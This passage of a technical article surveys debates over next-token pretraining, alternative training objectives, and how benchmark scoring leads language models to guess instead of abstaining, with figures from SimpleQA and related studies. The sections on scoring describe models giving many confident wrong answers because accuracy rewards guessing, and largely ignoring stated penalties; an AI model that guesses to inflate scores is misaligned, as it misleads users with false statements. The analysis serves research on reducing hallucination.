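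This is a mostly accurate description of pretraining, since a model with the lowest possible loss can still assign Sydney a higher probability than Canberra as the capital of Australia. But Sutton's conclusion doesn't follow if the purpose of the base model is to supply candidates for a later stage to test. The coverage results require only that good responses have enough probability, because the reward identifies which ones are good.

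Patel makes this practical case in his written reply, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and write whole applications, and he argues that they could not have done so from scratch. The arithmetic supports him, since a program that picks ten tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 will match a given ten-token answer once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, and so in practice would never earn a first reward. The random networks in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment learned without pretraining because they had only ten digits to choose from.

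Patel also cites two systems that play the board game Go. AlphaGo, which started from human games, and AlphaZero, which started from none, both became better than any human, though AlphaZero was the stronger. He concludes that human data is unnecessary at a large enough scale, but does no harm. However, Go is well suited to training without human data, because even a game between two random players ends with a winner.

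Patel also argues that imitation and reinforcement learning are not really different in kind. He describes predicting a token as reinforcement learning with a one-token episode and a reward that depends on how well the model predicted. This comparison holds only loosely. In a corpus with 70% Sydney and 30% Canberra, a model rewarded only for guessing the matching token would do best by always guessing Sydney. Cross-entropy instead keeps Canberra's probability at 0.3, so a verifier could later find it. This difference between the two objectives, which Patel plays down, is part of what makes prediction a useful start. Sutton answered in the interview that predicting tokens does not influence them, whereas an agent's actions change what it sees next.

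Sutton also argues from history. In his essay "The Bitter Lesson", he wrote that methods that build in human knowledge eventually lose to methods that make better use of computation. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful, but that in practice it always has been, possibly because researchers become attached to it. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that something similar can happen within a network. The models they trained with RLVR stayed close to their pretrained state and were slow to learn what that state represented badly.

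Sutton made an exception for mathematics, so success there does not refute him. A proof follows from its assumptions, so a model can have the goal of finding one, while knowledge of the physical world has to come from seeing the consequences of actions. Software is a harder case for him. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 column for The Argument, Kelsey Piper describes using Anthropic's Claude to modify a video game. When the game crashed, Claude found a screenshot of the error message, diagnosed the fault and fixed the code. A system built on text prediction had acted, observed a result it did not control, and corrected itself.

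That is one user's anecdote about one program, and it does not answer part of Sutton's objection, that a language model does not change when something unexpected happens. Claude could use the error message because it was in its context, but its parameters did not change, so it would approach the next game the same way unless someone gave it a record of what had happened.

Patel accepts this gap and adds that a model learns little from each attempt in RLVR. A pass or a fail carries at most one bit of information, and if the model succeeds 1% of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits, even if the attempt ran to tens of thousands of tokens. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that if systems that learn as people do were really close, the whole approach of training on verifiable outcomes would be doomed, since developers would not need to build in skills such as web browsing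 one at a time.

### LeCun and Alexander on what prediction teaches

Besides objecting that errors compound, LeCun argued in his 2024 interview that text holds too little information about the world. He estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about fifty times as much as the text used to train a large model at the time. He therefore wants to keep prediction as the foundation but apply it to video and other sensory data, predicting abstract descriptions instead of pixels. Sutton, by contrast, wants learning to start from action and reward.

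The byte count is a weak measure of the difference, since what people see changes little from one moment to the next and text already condenses what they have noticed. The argument is strongest for tasks such as handling objects, which people rarely describe in words. Results in mathematics and programming are weak evidence for or against it, because almost everything relevant in those fields can be written down.

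Scott Alexander objects to a different inference, in which people judge what a model can do by what it was trained to do. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), he compares training with evolution. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum is not thinking about either. Similarly, next-token prediction shaped the network, but the network may compute its predictions by any method that works. He also draws on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input. If that theory is right, human understanding also developed through prediction.

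His example from inside a model is an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model tracks its position in the line along a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares lengths by, in effect, rotating the curve. The loss did not require this method. Like the rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method is evidence that such a model does more than look up which word usually comes next.

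But the training task affects which methods a network finds, as the copying rule on star graphs and one-directional recall showed. Alexander allows for this when he says that differences between people and models depend partly on the prediction tasks that shaped each. His argument rules out dismissing language models quickly, but it gives no reason to expect prediction to teach any particular skill.

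Sutton could accept the comparison with the brain and still object that a person's next sensation depends partly on what the person has just done, whereas a model in pretraining never sees the result of its own output.

Piper defends language models on other grounds. She attributes almost all of their intelligent behaviour to post-training. To show how a model behaves without it, she asked GPT-2 who was president in 1880, and it continued her question with an invented passage about someone who resigned under fire. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is very weak, as she says, so this mostly illustrates how a base model responds to a question. One reader objected that nearly all the information is already in the base model. The pass@k results support the reader on mathematical ability, but Piper is right that a model which solves a problem once in a hundred attempts is of little use to someone who asks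 once.

Systems built on a pretrained base therefore answer the claim that such a base is a dead end, but they don't show that it is the best one available. Testing that would require a system of similar ability trained on experience or sensory data alone, and none of these critics points to one that can use language. Patel himself expects that a method that needs no human data will eventually prove better, and that language models may help to build it.

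## Changing the pretraining objective itself

Sutton would replace text prediction altogether. Several research teams have instead kept the text but changed how the model is scored. Most of their objectives still train the model to match the corpus, so if 70% of texts give Sydney as Australia's capital, the model will still favour Sydney.

### Predicting further ahead

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, trained models to predict several coming tokens at each position. Their models have a shared body and n output heads, the final layers that produce probabilities. The first head predicts the next token, the second predicts the one after it, and so on. The loss adds up all their errors:

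L = −Σₜ Σₖ ln p(xₜ₊ₖ | x₁, …, xₜ), with k running from 1 to n

The second head must predict its token without seeing the token just before it, which weakens teacher forcing. Each extra head replaced a layer of the shared body, so the models stayed the same size and took no longer to train.

The benefit depended on model size and subject. Among six models trained on code, the smallest (300 million parameters) did worse with extra heads, while the largest (13 billion) solved 12% more problems with them on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two programming tests. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text, four heads slightly lowered the average score on six multiple-choice tests, and two heads made no difference. On school arithmetic, two heads helped after 200 billion tokens of training but hurt after 500 billion.

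A few extra heads also can't help if the informative token comes after the ones they predict. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a single head that predicts a summary of the coming text, and adds that head's error to the ordinary loss. In the simple version, the summary lists which tokens will appear, in no particular order. Models trained this way solved star graphs on which both next-token and multi-token training failed. In the learned version, a second model reads the text from right to left, and the extra head is trained to match that model's internal representation of what follows.

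They trained models of 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The scores below are percentages. For mathematics and programming, they are the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Test | Next token only | Next two tokens | Next token and learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.5 |
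| MATH (competition problems) | 34.2 | 30.9 | 35.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 65.7 | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 47.8 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

In mathematics, the learned summary clearly beats two-token prediction but has no clear advantage over ordinary training. It also roughly doubles the compute, because the backward model is as large as the forward one. Mahajan and colleagues gave every method the same data but not the same compute, arguing that developers are running out of text faster than computing power. At 3 billion parameters, DeepSeek's variant of multi-token prediction did better on most of the tests.

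Training a model to predict later tokens, or summaries of later text, may help it learn a rule that it would not learn from next-token prediction alone. This does not correct errors that are common in the corpus, because the new targets come from that same corpus.

### Rewarding reasoning that helps to predict the text

Other teams let the model write out reasoning before it predicts a token of existing text, and use reinforcement learning to favour reasoning that improves the prediction. They measure this improvement in different ways.

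In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model earns 1 if its prediction matches the corpus and 0 if it doesn't. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, instead reward the gain in log-probability:

reward = ln p(next token | context, reasoning) − ln p̄(next token | context)

Here p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. *BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) passes the reasoning, without the original context, to a separate frozen model. The main part of the reward is the probability this model gives to the next word in the corpus.

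To see what these rewards favour, suppose again that the corpus gives Australia's capital as Sydney 70% of the time and Canberra 30% of the time, and that the predictions of the copy without reasoning already match those frequencies.

| Probabilities after reasoning | Average reward for matching the corpus | Average gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney 0.99, Canberra 0.01 | 0.70 | −0.78 |
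| Sydney 0.70, Canberra 0.30 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Sydney 0.01, Canberra 0.99 | 0.30 | −2.62 |

The matching reward is highest when the model always gives Sydney, while the log-probability reward, like cross-entropy, is highest when the model's probabilities match the corpus frequencies. Both give the lowest score to reasoning that correctly arrives at Canberra. The main part of the BOW reward behaves like the matching reward. Shen and colleagues added a penalty to stop the reasoning from collapsing onto a few specific words. The penalty grows as the frozen model's probabilities move away from those it gives when it reads the context directly.

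Errors in the corpus matter less when most of it is correct. Dong and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason. They trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions, using only the tokens that were hard for a small model to predict. On the hardest tokens, its accuracy rose from 20.4% when it predicted directly to 23.8% when it reasoned first. After a further round of RLVR, it solved 58.3% of 200 test questions, compared with 52.7% for a model that had skipped the training on hard tokens.

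Training a copy of the model on the same solutions with ordinary next-token prediction lowered its score from 51.2% to 10.7% before RLVR. This drop is probably weak evidence about next-token prediction in general. Published solutions leave out the long trial-and-error reasoning that the model had learned to write, so training on them may have made it stop reasoning that way. The new method also took a lot of compute. With eight attempts at each of 256 tokens per step, 1,000 steps required about two million chains of reasoning.

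Hatamizadeh and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, tested their method on base models. It raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, compared with 30.9 after ordinary training on the same text. Scoring one token can take 16 chains of thought of up to 2,048 tokens each, so they scored only one random token per document. Even so, training on 170 million tokens with their method used as much compute as ordinary training on 6 billion. In a separate experiment with equal compute, their method still averaged 43.4, against 38.0 for ordinary training.

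For a 12-billion-parameter model, the average score rose from 42.8 to 61.3. But after both versions received the same post-training, the lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. Post-training would therefore probably have supplied much of the original gain anyway, for example by training the model to reason before answering. On science questions, the new version scored higher when the program always picked the most likely token, but lower (64.8 against 66.9) when the researchers averaged over four runs.

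Shen and colleagues worked on a smaller scale, with about 45,000 words from 178 short mystery stories. The average score over ten tests rose from 69.7 to 70.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 67.1 to 67.4 for an 8-billion-parameter model. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the 7-billion-parameter model gained about two points and the 8-billion-parameter model lost less than one. This mixed result is roughly what one would expect from a reward that depends on the corpus.

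### Letting a stronger model judge the text

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) bases pretraining on the idea that a judge can score a model's continuation above the one in the corpus. The method splits documents into chunks of 128 tokens. For each chunk, an already trained model acts as the judge and compares several candidates, including the original text, a rewritten version and the new model's own attempts. The new model then learns either to imitate the best candidate or to prefer the best to the worst. Early in training the judge usually picks the original or the rewrite, and later it begins to pick the new model's own attempts too.

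The text before the chunk keeps any flaws it had, so the model practises writing good continuations of flawed text. It couldn't do this if developers had deleted bad documents instead.

Most of the experiments continued training a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Factuality scores were 36.2% higher and safety scores 18.5% higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary pretraining, and judges preferred the new model's text in up to 86.3% of comparisons. When the team trained from scratch, safety improved by 14.4%.

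This is closer to a reward for correctness, but the judge is a language model that makes errors. Before further training, the smaller of Tan and colleagues' two judges, an 8-billion-parameter model, tended to favour text that felt complete over text that fitted the context. The instructions for judging quality also put coherence first, and factual accuracy counts only when both candidates are coherent.

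The factuality judge has separate instructions to assume that the human continuation is accurate. This helps with arbitrary facts, since the judge can compare a generated birthday with the one in the document even if it has never seen that birthday before. Without the human text, it would have to rely on its own knowledge and could accept any plausible date. But if the document wrongly says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the instructions still tell the judge to treat that as true.

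The factuality score could also discourage guessing. Since the judge checks only for inaccuracies, a continuation that omits an unknown birthday should score better than one that gives a wrong date. None of the other objectives here has this property, though some researchers have changed the loss by adding a special "I don't know" token. But vague text may also score well, as it did on TruthfulQA, unless the quality judge penalizes it.

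The method takes a lot of extra compute because the new model has to generate its attempts and the quality judge compares every pair of candidates, which for 16 candidates would mean 120 pairs per chunk. It also needs an existing strong model, and developers have so far made those with next-token prediction.

### Matching whole generated passages

Energy-based fine-tuning scores the model's own output without a judge or a verifier. It is a method for later training, but it addresses the mismatch between true prefixes and generated ones that teacher forcing creates. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, compare the average properties of generated passages with those of real ones. A frozen copy of the model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called features. For each context, the loss is

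L = ‖average features of generated text − average features of real text‖²

and the full objective adds a weighted cross-entropy term. In practice, the model generates several continuations of only eight tokens each. A continuation earns more reward the closer its features are to those of the real text, and less the closer they are to those of the other attempts, so the model doesn't benefit from producing the same continuation every time.

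*Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (2026), the team's summary for Harvard's Kempner Institute, reports experiments on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On programming problems, the method matched or exceeded RLVR's accuracy without running tests on the code. It also achieved lower cross-entropy on held-out text than supervised fine-tuning, which trains on cross-entropy directly. RLVR raised cross-entropy above the base model's. Generating the continuations adds compute, and the team limits this by starting from many points in a document at once.

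The model is still trained to match the text. If the features are detailed enough, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the true distribution of the training data, just as with cross-entropy. The gains in accuracy came from data such as reference solutions to programming problems, where a closer match to the text usually means a better answer. The advantage over RLVR is that this training can improve answers without distorting the model's probabilities, which a later stage might need to decide when to abstain.

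### Preparing the distribution for reinforcement learning

*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes pretraining to suit the reinforcement learning that follows. It starts from the fact that cross-entropy is equivalent to a kind of reinforcement learning on single tokens, in which the model samples a token and gets a reward of 1/p if it matches the corpus and 0 otherwise, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This makes Patel's comparison between the two methods exact. A matching token gets a reward of 100 if its probability was 0.01, but only 2 if it was 0.5. The larger rewards for unlikely tokens keep Canberra's probability from falling to zero.

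Their version replaces 1/p with

(1/p)^((1−p)^β)

When β is zero, the objective is ordinary cross-entropy. For a token with a probability of 0.5, a β of −0.25 raises the reward from 2 to 2.28, and a β of 0.5 lowers it to 1.63. In the experiments, the negative value made predictions sharper and the positive value made them flatter. A second change slightly penalizes tokens outside the model's 100 most likely. Both changes should add almost no compute, because the model calculates these probabilities anyway.

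Wu and colleagues pretrained models of 1 to 20 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then put three of them through mid-training and RLVR on mathematics. In the 4- and 10-billion-parameter models, the setting that produced sharper predictions did better on average accuracy, majority votes and the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, although flatter predictions might be expected to help by giving reinforcement learning more to explore. Models with the flatter setting lost variety early in RLVR, and their answers became much shorter.

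One likely reason is that small probabilities on useless tokens compound over a long solution. Sharpening can remove these probabilities while keeping the alternatives that matter. The advantage seems to depend on model size, since after pretraining the smallest model averaged 31.4 with the sharper setting and 31.6 with ordinary cross-entropy.

Neither change affects which token counts as right. They make it easier to find correct answers during later training with a reward, and that reward determines which answers count as correct.

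### Use in large models

Multi-token prediction has the clearest record of adoption. Mahajan and colleagues name DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-3 as large systems that use it. The extra heads add no training time, and when the model generates text, they can propose several tokens at once for the first head to check. Gloeckle and colleagues measured a threefold speed-up on code with this method. The faster generation may have contributed as much to adoption as any gain in accuracy.

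The evidence for the other objectives comes from research experiments with models of at most 20 billion parameters. Companies disclose too little about their newest models to rule out wider use, but the extra computation is an obvious obstacle for methods that generate reasoning or use a judge throughout pretraining. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained their 12-billion-parameter model on only 250 million tokens with the new objective, after 19.8 trillion tokens of ordinary training.

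## How scoring decides whether a model guesses or abstains

Whether a model should answer when it is unsure depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −L. A model that has a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p)L

points from answering. This is more than the 0 points for abstaining when p is above the confidence threshold

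t = L / (1 + L)

The table shows the threshold for four penalties, and what a model with a 60% chance of being right can expect from answering.

| Penalty for an error (L) | Threshold (t) | Expected score at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t converts them to the first scale. At t = 0.75, for example, scores of 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3.

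The idea predates language models. Kalai and colleagues cite C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejected cases in recognition systems, and people often call answering only when confidence exceeds a penalty-based threshold Chow's rule. The rule works only as well as the estimate of p. A model that estimates its chance of being right at 90%, but is right 60% of the time, will answer at L = 3 and lose 0.6 points per question on average.

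### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so an error scores the same as an abstention. The penalty for an error, L, is therefore zero, as is the threshold for answering, and any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score.

Kalai and colleagues prove this for any beliefs a test-taker might have about the right answer. They assume a finite number of possible answers, at least one of which the grader would accept. The answers' probabilities of being accepted then add up to at least 1, so some answer has a chance of earning a point, while an abstention has none.

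A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers will get about three right. It scores higher on accuracy than a model that says "I don't know" every time, although it makes about 997 false statements. A penalty of more than 1/364 of a point per error would reverse this ranking, because a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right would then lose points on average.

Two OpenAI models show the same effect on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues report the first three rows below, as percentages of questions. The last two rows are scores calculated from those percentages, in points per 100 questions.

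| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Wrong | 76.8 | 20.8 |
| No answer | 2.6 | 63.2 |
| Score at L = 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 |
| Score at L = 3 | −209.8 | −46.4 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just over 0.08 per wrong answer is enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead. If the penalty is L = 1, a model that abstained on every question would score 0 and beat them both. GPT-5-mini was right on only 43% of the questions it answered, below the 50% needed to break even at that penalty.

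GPT-5-mini was more accurate than o4-mini when Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini left 1.5% of questions unanswered and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. It answered about 62 more questions in every 100 than before and got about six more right. If its other answers stayed much the same, it was right on roughly 9% of the questions it had previously declined to answer, so most of those abstentions had prevented an error.

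*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper that introduced SimpleQA, uses an F-score rather than accuracy as the test's headline score. The F-score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model that attempts every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%, but a model that is right on 80% of its attempts can match that score by getting only 19% of all questions right.

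The F-score still rewards many poor guesses. It equals twice the number of correct answers, divided by the sum of the number of questions and the number of attempts, so one more guess raises it whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. GPT-5-mini's F-score on the figures above is about 23%, so any guess with a better than 12% chance of being right would raise it. According to the paper, a single score avoids this loophole if it gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −p for a wrong answer, where p is a fixed penalty.

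### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten evaluations that appeared on four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, were collections of existing tests. The other two were SWE-bench, which has 2,294 software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 expert-level questions.

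| How the test treats an abstention | Tests |
|---|---|
| Generally no credit | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Omni-MATH, IFEval, BIG-Bench Hard, MATH (hardest level), MuSR, SWE-bench, HLE |
| Slight credit | WildBench |

Even WildBench, in which a language model marks replies to real users' requests out of ten, may favour an error over an abstention. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and "I don't know" fits that description fairly well. A fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

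The leaderboards were a small selection. The full HELM collection contains hundreds of tests, including one on social bias in which "can't tell" is the right answer to many questions. One question asks whether a Christian or a Muslim seen running from a bombing probably planted the bomb. HLE reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues don't accept this as a measure of hallucination, because a model that got everything wrong and gave each answer 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

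Kalai and colleagues also argue that these scores shape models, because developers use them to choose training data, architectures and algorithms. In basic RLVR, accuracy shapes the model directly because it is the reward. In the announcement of their 2025 preprint, they conclude that adding a few hallucination tests will have little effect while hundreds of others penalise abstention, so they want the main tests to be scored differently.

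The review doesn't measure how strongly leaderboards influence developers, which is harder to establish. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below an older model on SimpleQA accuracy. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score", which subtracts errors from correct answers, so the threshold for answering is 50% confidence. Developers therefore sometimes accept lower accuracy in return for fewer errors, at least on tests of factual recall.

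### Stating the penalty in the question

Adding a penalty for wrong answers creates a new problem if the model isn't told about it. A model that guesses because it was trained to maximize accuracy will look reckless, and a cautious one will lose marks on a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers. OpenAI's published rules for its models don't say how large the penalty should be. They only rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is compatible with any positive penalty L.

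Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring in the question itself. A rubric for t = 0.75 includes an instruction to abstain if the model's probability of being correct is below 75%, and counts an abstention as 75% correct. When there is no penalty for wrong answers, the instruction is to make a best guess. Students also guess more in an exam than in conversation because they know how the exam is marked.

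A simple method was tested on four models in February 2026 to see which kind of scoring would encourage developers to reduce hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the program returns the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. The baseline is the average score of the two answers without the check.

Each cell below gives the average score per SimpleQA question without the check, then with it.

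| Model | L = 0, rule hidden | L = 1, rule hidden | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model, so a developer who chose methods by accuracy would reject it. The difference between the first two columns is the error rate, which fell from about 28% of questions to 9% for Gemini and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. Gemini lost about 10 correct answers for every 19 errors it avoided, and GPT-5 lost 7 for every 30. The check is therefore worth using for Gemini if the penalty for an error is more than about half a point,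 and for GPT-5 if it is more than about a quarter of a point.

The second column shows that a penalty makes the check worthwhile even if the model doesn't know about the penalty. Telling the model also helps, because it can then adjust its behaviour. Grok's score at L = 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 just from being told the rule, slightly more than it gained from the check under hidden scoring. Claude Opus 4.5 gained most from permission to guess. Its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46, which cut GPT-5's lead over it from 12 points to 4, so part of the original gap reflected Claude's readiness to abstain.

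The small gains in the third column come from giving the model a second attempt. Abstaining can't raise accuracy, so at L = 0 Kalai and colleagues replaced the agreement check with a prompt to pick the better of the model's two answers. A developer would have a reason to adopt the whole procedure at every penalty level, but abstaining helps only when errors are penalized.

The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores at L = 3 and L = 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. The check improved their scores at both penalties.

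### Unstated stakes, unequal harms and hedged answers

People rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot something. Someone who asks about a drug dose won't add that a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model could do well under open rubrics and still fail to recognise when caution is needed. Kalai and colleagues accept that hidden scoring is closer to normal use in this respect. They suggest that tests with hidden penalties suited to each question could measure whether a model recognises how serious an error would be, although those penalties are difficult to set. Open rubrics test only whether the model can act on a stated level of risk, which Kalai and colleagues call "behavioral calibration".

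Errors also differ in how harmful they are. Inventing an expansion of an acronym usually matters less than inventing a weight limit for a lift, and overstating that limit is worse than understating it. Stating the penalty L means the grader doesn't have to judge how severe each error is, but someone still has to choose L, and a single value penalizes overstating and understating the limit equally.

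The three categories also don't distinguish hedged answers, such as "I would guess 1912", from confident ones. Under SimpleQA's instructions, an answer that contradicts the reference answer is incorrect even if it is hedged. Kalai and colleagues say that they deliberately kept the categories simple and that tests should be adapted to handle expressions of uncertainty.

One extension is to ask for an answer with a confidence q and score it at every threshold from 0 to 1, treating it as an answer where t is below q and as an abstention elsewhere. With 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error, the average score is expected to be

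pq + (1 − q²)/2

which is highest when q = p. A model that is right 60% of the time can expect 0.68 if it says 60%, but only 0.60 if it always claims to be certain. A score with this property, where honest probabilities do best, is called a proper scoring rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out that such rules can be built up from scores at single thresholds. This handles explicit probabilities, but a grader would still have to decide what number "I would guess" stands for.

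### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Open rubrics are meant to test models, and stating a penalty in one does not ensure that a model will act on it. In most independent tests, models responded weakly or not at all to the penalty.

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) told six models from 2024 how right answers, wrong answers and refusals would be scored on multiple-choice questions. In one condition a right answer scored zero and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never help. The models still refused only 6–42% of questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. When the researchers presented the same bet as pure gambling, without a science question, the models declined it 93–99% of the time.

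The models could therefore do the reasoning on its own but often failed to combine it with answering a question. Wu and colleagues then split the task into separate prompts for answering, estimating confidence and deciding whether to answer. On GPQA with L = 8, this raised the average score from −3.47 to −1.31, still well below the score of 0 for refusing every question. When penalties were small and guessing was worthwhile, the separate prompts lowered scores slightly because the models refused too often.

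Newer models did little better. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 models on school arithmetic, medical questions and GPQA, with penalties of 1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of questions wrong. With 1 point for a correct answer and a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time loses 9.1 points per question on average.

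At most part of the explanation is that the models did not know they were likely to be wrong. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models for their answers and their confidence, with penalties of up to 100. Neither the confidence nor the rate of abstention changed much as the penalty rose, even when the prompt told the models to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer. The researchers then decided for the models when to abstain, by applying the threshold t = L/(1 + L) to the stated confidence. On HLE, with penalties of at least 10, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But no model scored above zero, because the models were also overconfident.

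The most favourable independent results come from a test that gave models the threshold directly. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned SimpleQA into a four-option test and told models to abstain if their confidence was below T%, with T from 0 to 100. Four models used both their confidence and the threshold to decide whether to answer. Without stating a threshold, the researchers also altered internal activity linked to confidence in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The abstention rate was 66.5% when they lowered the model's confidence and 7.0% when they raised it, which is good evidence that confidence affects the model's decision.

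A model that responds to a threshold may still not follow it. Moon notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions in this test when the threshold was 10%. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so the model should have answered every question. Abstention also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

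These results suggest that large models respond better to a stated threshold than to a penalty they must use to calculate the threshold themselves. Kalai and colleagues' rubrics also state the threshold, and the four models they tested abstained more as it rose. The tests also differed in their models and questions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording. *I-CALM* (2026) found that prompts worked best when they combined several elements. The model gave less reliable answers when the prompt left out the payoffs, and it abstained far too often when the prompt didn't ask for its confidence.

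Moon tested Kalai and colleagues' wording on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and 5.5 points without it. A model may therefore abstain often just because the prompt lists abstaining as a permitted reply.

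A model that follows the rule and doesn't change its beliefs should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Moon found that models did this on up to 40% of their questions. Moon also tested whether the models lacked an estimate of their own reliability by showing them a candidate answer and telling them the probability that it was right. The threshold still had very little effect on whether they gave the answer.

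The models were small, and the work has a single author. Eight other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, also barely responded to the threshold when they had the extra line. The results don't contradict those for the much larger models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, but they count against the 2025 announcement's suggestion that small models may find it easier to know their limits. A small model may have useful information about its limits and still not act on it.

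A program can apply the threshold instead of the model. Moon asked each model for the probability that its answer was true, corrected these estimates using questions with known answers, and kept only answers whose corrected probability was above the threshold. The method kept answers to 46% of questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5, it scored clearly better than the "I abstain" prompt, mostly because it answered more questions. At the two higher thresholds, the method and the prompt scored about the same.

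The method depends on having marked answers to similar questions. When Moon corrected the estimates using one trivia test, TriviaQA, and applied the same correction to another, PopQA, the program answered 29% of questions at t = 0.75 and scored worse than it would have by abstaining on every question.

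## Teaching abstention with training examples

Telling a model the penalty for errors usually doesn't make it abstain at the right times, so researchers have tried to train it to do so. The simplest methods keep the next-token loss and change the text it applies to. If the target response to a question is "I don't know", cross-entropy raises the probability of those words after that question and others like it. On the web, people write those words to report their own ignorance. In these methods, the targets report the model's. (VeriFY and similar methods use examples for a different purpose, to teach a model to check an answer before giving it.)

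### Estimating what a model knows

Developers sample the pretrained model's answers to questions with known answers, grade them, and use the grades to estimate which questions the model can answer. For those questions, the training target is the correct answer. For the others, it is an abstention. Developers then fine-tune the model on the questions and their targets.

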